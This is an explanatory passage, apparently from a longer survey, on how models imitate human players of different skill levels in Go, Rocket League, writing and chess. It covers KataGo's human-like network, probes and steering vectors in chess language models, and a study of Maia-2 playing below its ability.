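Active amateurs would be better subjects for the missing tests than grandmasters. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of games. Hanna had an average of 57 real games per pair, and with 1,000 the error would be about a quarter as large. Hundreds of Lichess players have more than 20,000 games.

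## Using the method where skill is not measured so well

Few activities other than chess leave behind thousands of recorded games per person, each with a rating attached. The steps described so far depend on such records in at least five ways:

| Condition | What chess supplies | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| A rating for every player | A number from past results | The model learns a mixture of all levels, and nobody can check which level it imitates |
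| A record of what the player saw | The board, the earlier moves and usually the clock | The effects of missing information look like randomness or personal habit |
| A fixed set of actions | A short list of legal moves | It is unclear whether a prediction matches what the person did |
| One shared aim | Winning | A mistake looks the same as a choice that serves another aim |
| Thousands of decisions per person | Long game histories | An individual model overfits, and too few decisions remain to test it |

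Hanna chose chess for some of the same reasons, and added that a game, unlike a conversation, leaves little doubt about what happened.

### What a rating leaves out

Even when every player has a rating, the rating only summarises results. Suppose one player draws every game against 1500-rated opponents, and another wins half and loses half. Elo's formula rates both at about 1500, although they probably play very differently. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single score may not capture the several parts of skill, such as positional judgement and calculation. A model conditioned on rating therefore averages over the different ways players reach the same rating.

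A model of the average 1700 player is good enough for a sparring partner that only has to be the right strength. It is less useful to a 1500 player who wants to know what to change, because that player may not play like the average 1700 player after gaining 200 points.

### Go: rank and period as separate inputs

Go meets most of the five conditions. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Amateur ranks run from about 20 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan.

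The open-source Go engine KataGo has had a separate network that imitates human players since July 2024. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, it learned from many human games by players of all ranks and from different periods. The documentation lists settings from 20 kyu to 9 dan, each with one version for the opening style of 2016 and another for the style that followed AlphaZero. For professionals, the user chooses a year between 1800 and 2023 instead of a rank. The network can therefore separate changes in fashion from changes in strength, which none of the chess models' rating inputs allow.

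Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested the network on 1,000 games per rank from the server Fox Go. As with Maia, accuracy was highest when the rank setting was at or near the players' own rank. Accuracy rose from 40.0% for 16-kyu players to 56.3% for 9-dan players, so weaker players are harder to predict in Go too. Hsueh and Ikeda always chose the period setting that suited the games, so their results don't show how much that setting adds.

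They also had the network play 200 games against each of three programs of known rank, with its own rank set to match:

| Opponent | Wins when always playing the most probable move | Wins when sampling moves |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go, 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28.0% |
| Pachi, 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| Pachi, 2 dan | 96.0% | 24.5% |

The majority-vote effect from chess is even more obvious here. Temperatures of about 0.83 to 0.95 brought the win rate close to 50% in versions that also included the correction described below. The right temperature differed between opponents without a clear pattern. The programs' ranks come from another server, so a difference between rank scales may explain part of the mismatch, but it can't explain the gap between the two ways of choosing moves.

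The network also played too far from the opponent's last stone. On a distance scale where a neighbouring point scores 2, the average was 6.6 for 16-kyu players and 11.6 for the network imitating them. In one game between 1-kyu players, the network assigned a probability of 72% to a valuable move elsewhere and 8% to the player's actual reply, right beside the last stone. Hsueh and Ikeda increased the probabilities of nearby moves, which raised accuracy by 6.8 points at 16 kyu and 1.5 points at 9 dan.

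This fault may come from how they ran the network. They write that the network doesn't use earlier positions. But according to KataGo's documentation, its analysis ignores the game's history by default, and users should turn history on for human-like play because people respond to recent moves. If the tests used the default, the network had no information about where the opponent had just played, and the correction supplied some of that information.

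As in chess, a network that imitates the strongest players lacks their calculation. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* compares the network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading". Blending in KataGo's ordinary self-play network raised the accuracy of Hsueh and Ikeda's predictions on professional games by 1.3 points for 2012 and 2.0 points for 2022. Carlson reports a similar pattern in Go and chess when a model combines human predictions with engine analysis.

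Ranks in Go are no more reliable than chess ratings. The documentation warns that the training data contains wrongly recorded ranks, games by people who cheated with AI, and players who misrepresent their strength. When someone loses on purpose to keep a low rank, the network learns those losses as typical of the rank. The strength that a rank represents can also change over time. A forum post, *Quantifying OGS's rank deflation over time*, used the human network to estimate the strength of players on the Online Go Server. It estimated that many players with weak ranks before 2021 were much stronger than players with the same ranks after the site adjusted its scale. Someone replied asking whether changes in playing style could have affected the estimates, which is hard to rule out because they come from moves alone.

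### Rocket League: continuous control and an incomplete record

Rocket League is a video game in which cars play football. Like chess, it has a shared aim and plenty of recorded games, but it has no list of legal moves and no complete record of what players did. Omi and colleagues used 2.2 million one-on-one replays, which describe each moment with 49 numbers, including the positions and speeds of both cars and the ball. They had to correct for the replays missing some of the controls that players used in the air, and for a sampling rate that varied from 24 to 27 moments per second.

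They also had to create a fixed set of actions. They reduced five controls, such as steering, to three settings each and the other three to on or off, which gives 3⁵ × 2³ = 1,944 combinations. A prediction counted as correct only if all eight controls matched.

The base model was trained on more than 800,000 players, most of whom had five games or fewer. Omi and colleagues then learned style vectors, as in chess, for 2,000 players with 100 games each. Average accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, with individual players ranging from 44% to 72%. The vectors removed about 6% of the base model's errors, compared with 10% in chess. The gain is modest, and as in chess, some of it may reflect only the player's level.

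The task is easier than it looks from the 0.05% accuracy of random guessing, because players often hold the same controls for several samples in a row. Repeating the last action would be a more demanding baseline. This repetition also means that the number of samples overstates the evidence about a player. A hundred five-minute games contain about 750,000 samples, but far fewer separate decisions.

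The vectors were still enough to identify most Rocket League players (see the earlier section on identification). But Omi and colleagues couldn't repeat their chess experiments on changing a player's style, because simulating games took too many resources and Rocket League has no standard measures like those Stockfish provides for king danger or the use of bishops. Without such measures, it is difficult to say what a style vector represents, even if it predicts the player's actions well.

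### Authors: no score for skill

Unlike chess, writing has no rating, no single aim and no short list of actions. Tang and colleagues still tried the Maia4All method on authors, using the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. Text replaced the position, and the next token (a word or part of a word) replaced the move. They trained on 100 prototype authors with plenty of text on Project Gutenberg, a library of free books. They then gave each of 30 other authors a starting embedding based on similar prototypes and tuned it on 1,000 to 3,000 tokens.

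With 2,000 tokens, the prototype stage reduced perplexity by 1.7%, from 16.84 to 16.55. The same comparison in chess, with 20 games per player, gave a 4.5% reduction. The prototype stage improved predictions for 22 of the 30 authors and made them slightly worse for the other eight.

Even this small effect may overstate what the method learned about individuals. Tang and colleagues chose authors whom the original model predicted poorly, which left more room for improvement. The prototype stage also trained the model on many more Project Gutenberg books, which might improve predictions for any author on the site. Subject matter may also explain some of the improvement. For Herbert Strang and Richard Stead, who wrote adventure stories for young readers, the best matches were Robert Louis Stevenson and Anthony Hope. A model can predict adventure stories better by assigning higher probability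 to words such as "ship" and "sword", without having learned how these authors build sentences.

The network that matched authors to prototypes recognised the right prototype author from a passage 94.7% of the time, against 1% for guessing. As with chess players, telling people apart was much easier than predicting what they would do next. Tang and colleagues suggest measuring style more directly in future, using linguistic features or human experts' judgement. Neither their trial nor those measures would show whether the model writes as *well* as the author, because the data include no ratings of quality.

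### Skill in a model trained without ratings

A model may have information about skill even when it isn't given ratings. If good and bad players continue a game differently, estimating their level helps to predict the next move. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for such an estimate in two small language models trained on the plain text of 16 million Lichess games, without ratings.

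He used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, to predict whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050 from the model's state between moves 25 and 35. The probe was correct 90.5% of the time for the larger, 50-million-parameter model and 69.3% for an untrained copy. Training had therefore made skill much easier to detect from the model's state, although distinguishing two groups 500 points apart is an easy test. When he used the probe to estimate the exact rating, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

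A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Karvonen also changed the model's internal state. He averaged it over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added a multiple of the difference, v, while the model played:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the internal state at one layer and α sets the size of the change. A negative α should make the model play worse. The larger model played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish's lowest level, rated about 1300. The table shows its score, with a draw counting as half a win:

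| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The gain from the normal position is small, perhaps because the average training game was already at a higher level than the model could reach. The drop to 11.9% is hard to interpret. More than 98% of the moves were still legal, but Karvonen didn't test whether they resembled the moves of weak players or only those of a damaged model.

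The probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as games between weak players, although the first 20 moves had been chosen at random. The model had apparently treated an odd situation as evidence of low skill. Karvonen suggests that it then continued as weak players would, and that adding the vector restored part of its ability.

Karvonen still needed ratings to train the probe and to sort the games for the vector, but only for thousands of the 16 million games.

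Kuboki and colleagues estimate a player's missing skill label from the player's moves. They calculate how probable the moves are under imitation models of several levels, and combine these probabilities with the size of the player's errors and a separate strength score. With ten games, the method chose the correct rank group 80% of the time in Go, which had 11 groups, and 74% of the time in chess, which had eight. With 20 games, accuracy rose to 92% in Go and 86% in chess. Leaving out the imitation models lowered the ten-game accuracy by five to seven percentage points.

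These results probably overstate the method's accuracy. Each set of games came from randomly chosen members of a rank group, not from one person, so unusual habits averaged out. Ten games by one player with a strange repertoire could all skew the estimate in the same direction. From a single game, the method was right 38% of the time in Go and 32% in chess. Training it also required tens of thousands of games with known ranks.

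In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) later studied what changes inside Maia-2, which does receive ratings, when it plays at a lower level. They collected more than a million positions where it blunders at the lowest rating setting but plays the best move at some higher one. They then trained probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes' average accuracy stayed near 96% at every rating setting, so the model still represented the threats that it failed to answer.

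The researchers next retrained only the output layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move, and made a separate version for each of 71 facts. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on internal states from the highest rating setting. Without retraining, strengthening the internal features linked to the relevant fact raised the share to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it to only 16.3%.

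Jiao and colleagues conclude that the lower setting changes what Maia-2 represents less than how it uses that information. The retrained layers worked somewhat like hints, since a layer trained for one kind of threat usually did worse than the original on positions involving other kinds. The 172 facts also concern only the current board, so whether Maia-2 still represents long plans at low settings remains untested.

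### Asking an AI system for "a skilled person"

Language models also learn from records of many people, and Jiao and colleagues mention users who ask a model to act as a world-class programmer. Such a request can work as intended only if either the data or the model separates skill from everything else that varies between people. The experiments in games give reasons to check whether skill has been separated from habits, aims and circumstances.

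A model can get closer to players' habits without getting much closer to their skill. In Hanna's games between models of elite players, one method brought both the results and the openings slightly closer to the real ones, while another brought the openings much closer but hardly affected the results. A player's aim also matters, because deliberate losses look like weak play in the record. Circumstances matter too. In Karvonen's test with random openings, changing the starting position was enough to lower the model's apparent skill.

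In chess, a researcher can detect these confusions with ratings and an engine. Jiao and colleagues note that proficiency and knowledge are both hard to measure in language, and that prompting a model to imitate a certain level doesn't show that it has done so. They don't claim that language models adjust their level as Maia-2 does. Based on their design, a researcher could test a language model by keeping the problem and the model fixed, changing only the requested level, and scoring the answers against an independent measure of skill.

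Models that simulate pupils need a further check. A model set to a beginner's level can choose a move that ignores a threat while still representing that threat internally, which a real beginner may not do. Jiao and colleagues therefore warn that a model can reproduce a pupil's mistakes without reproducing what the pupil knows.
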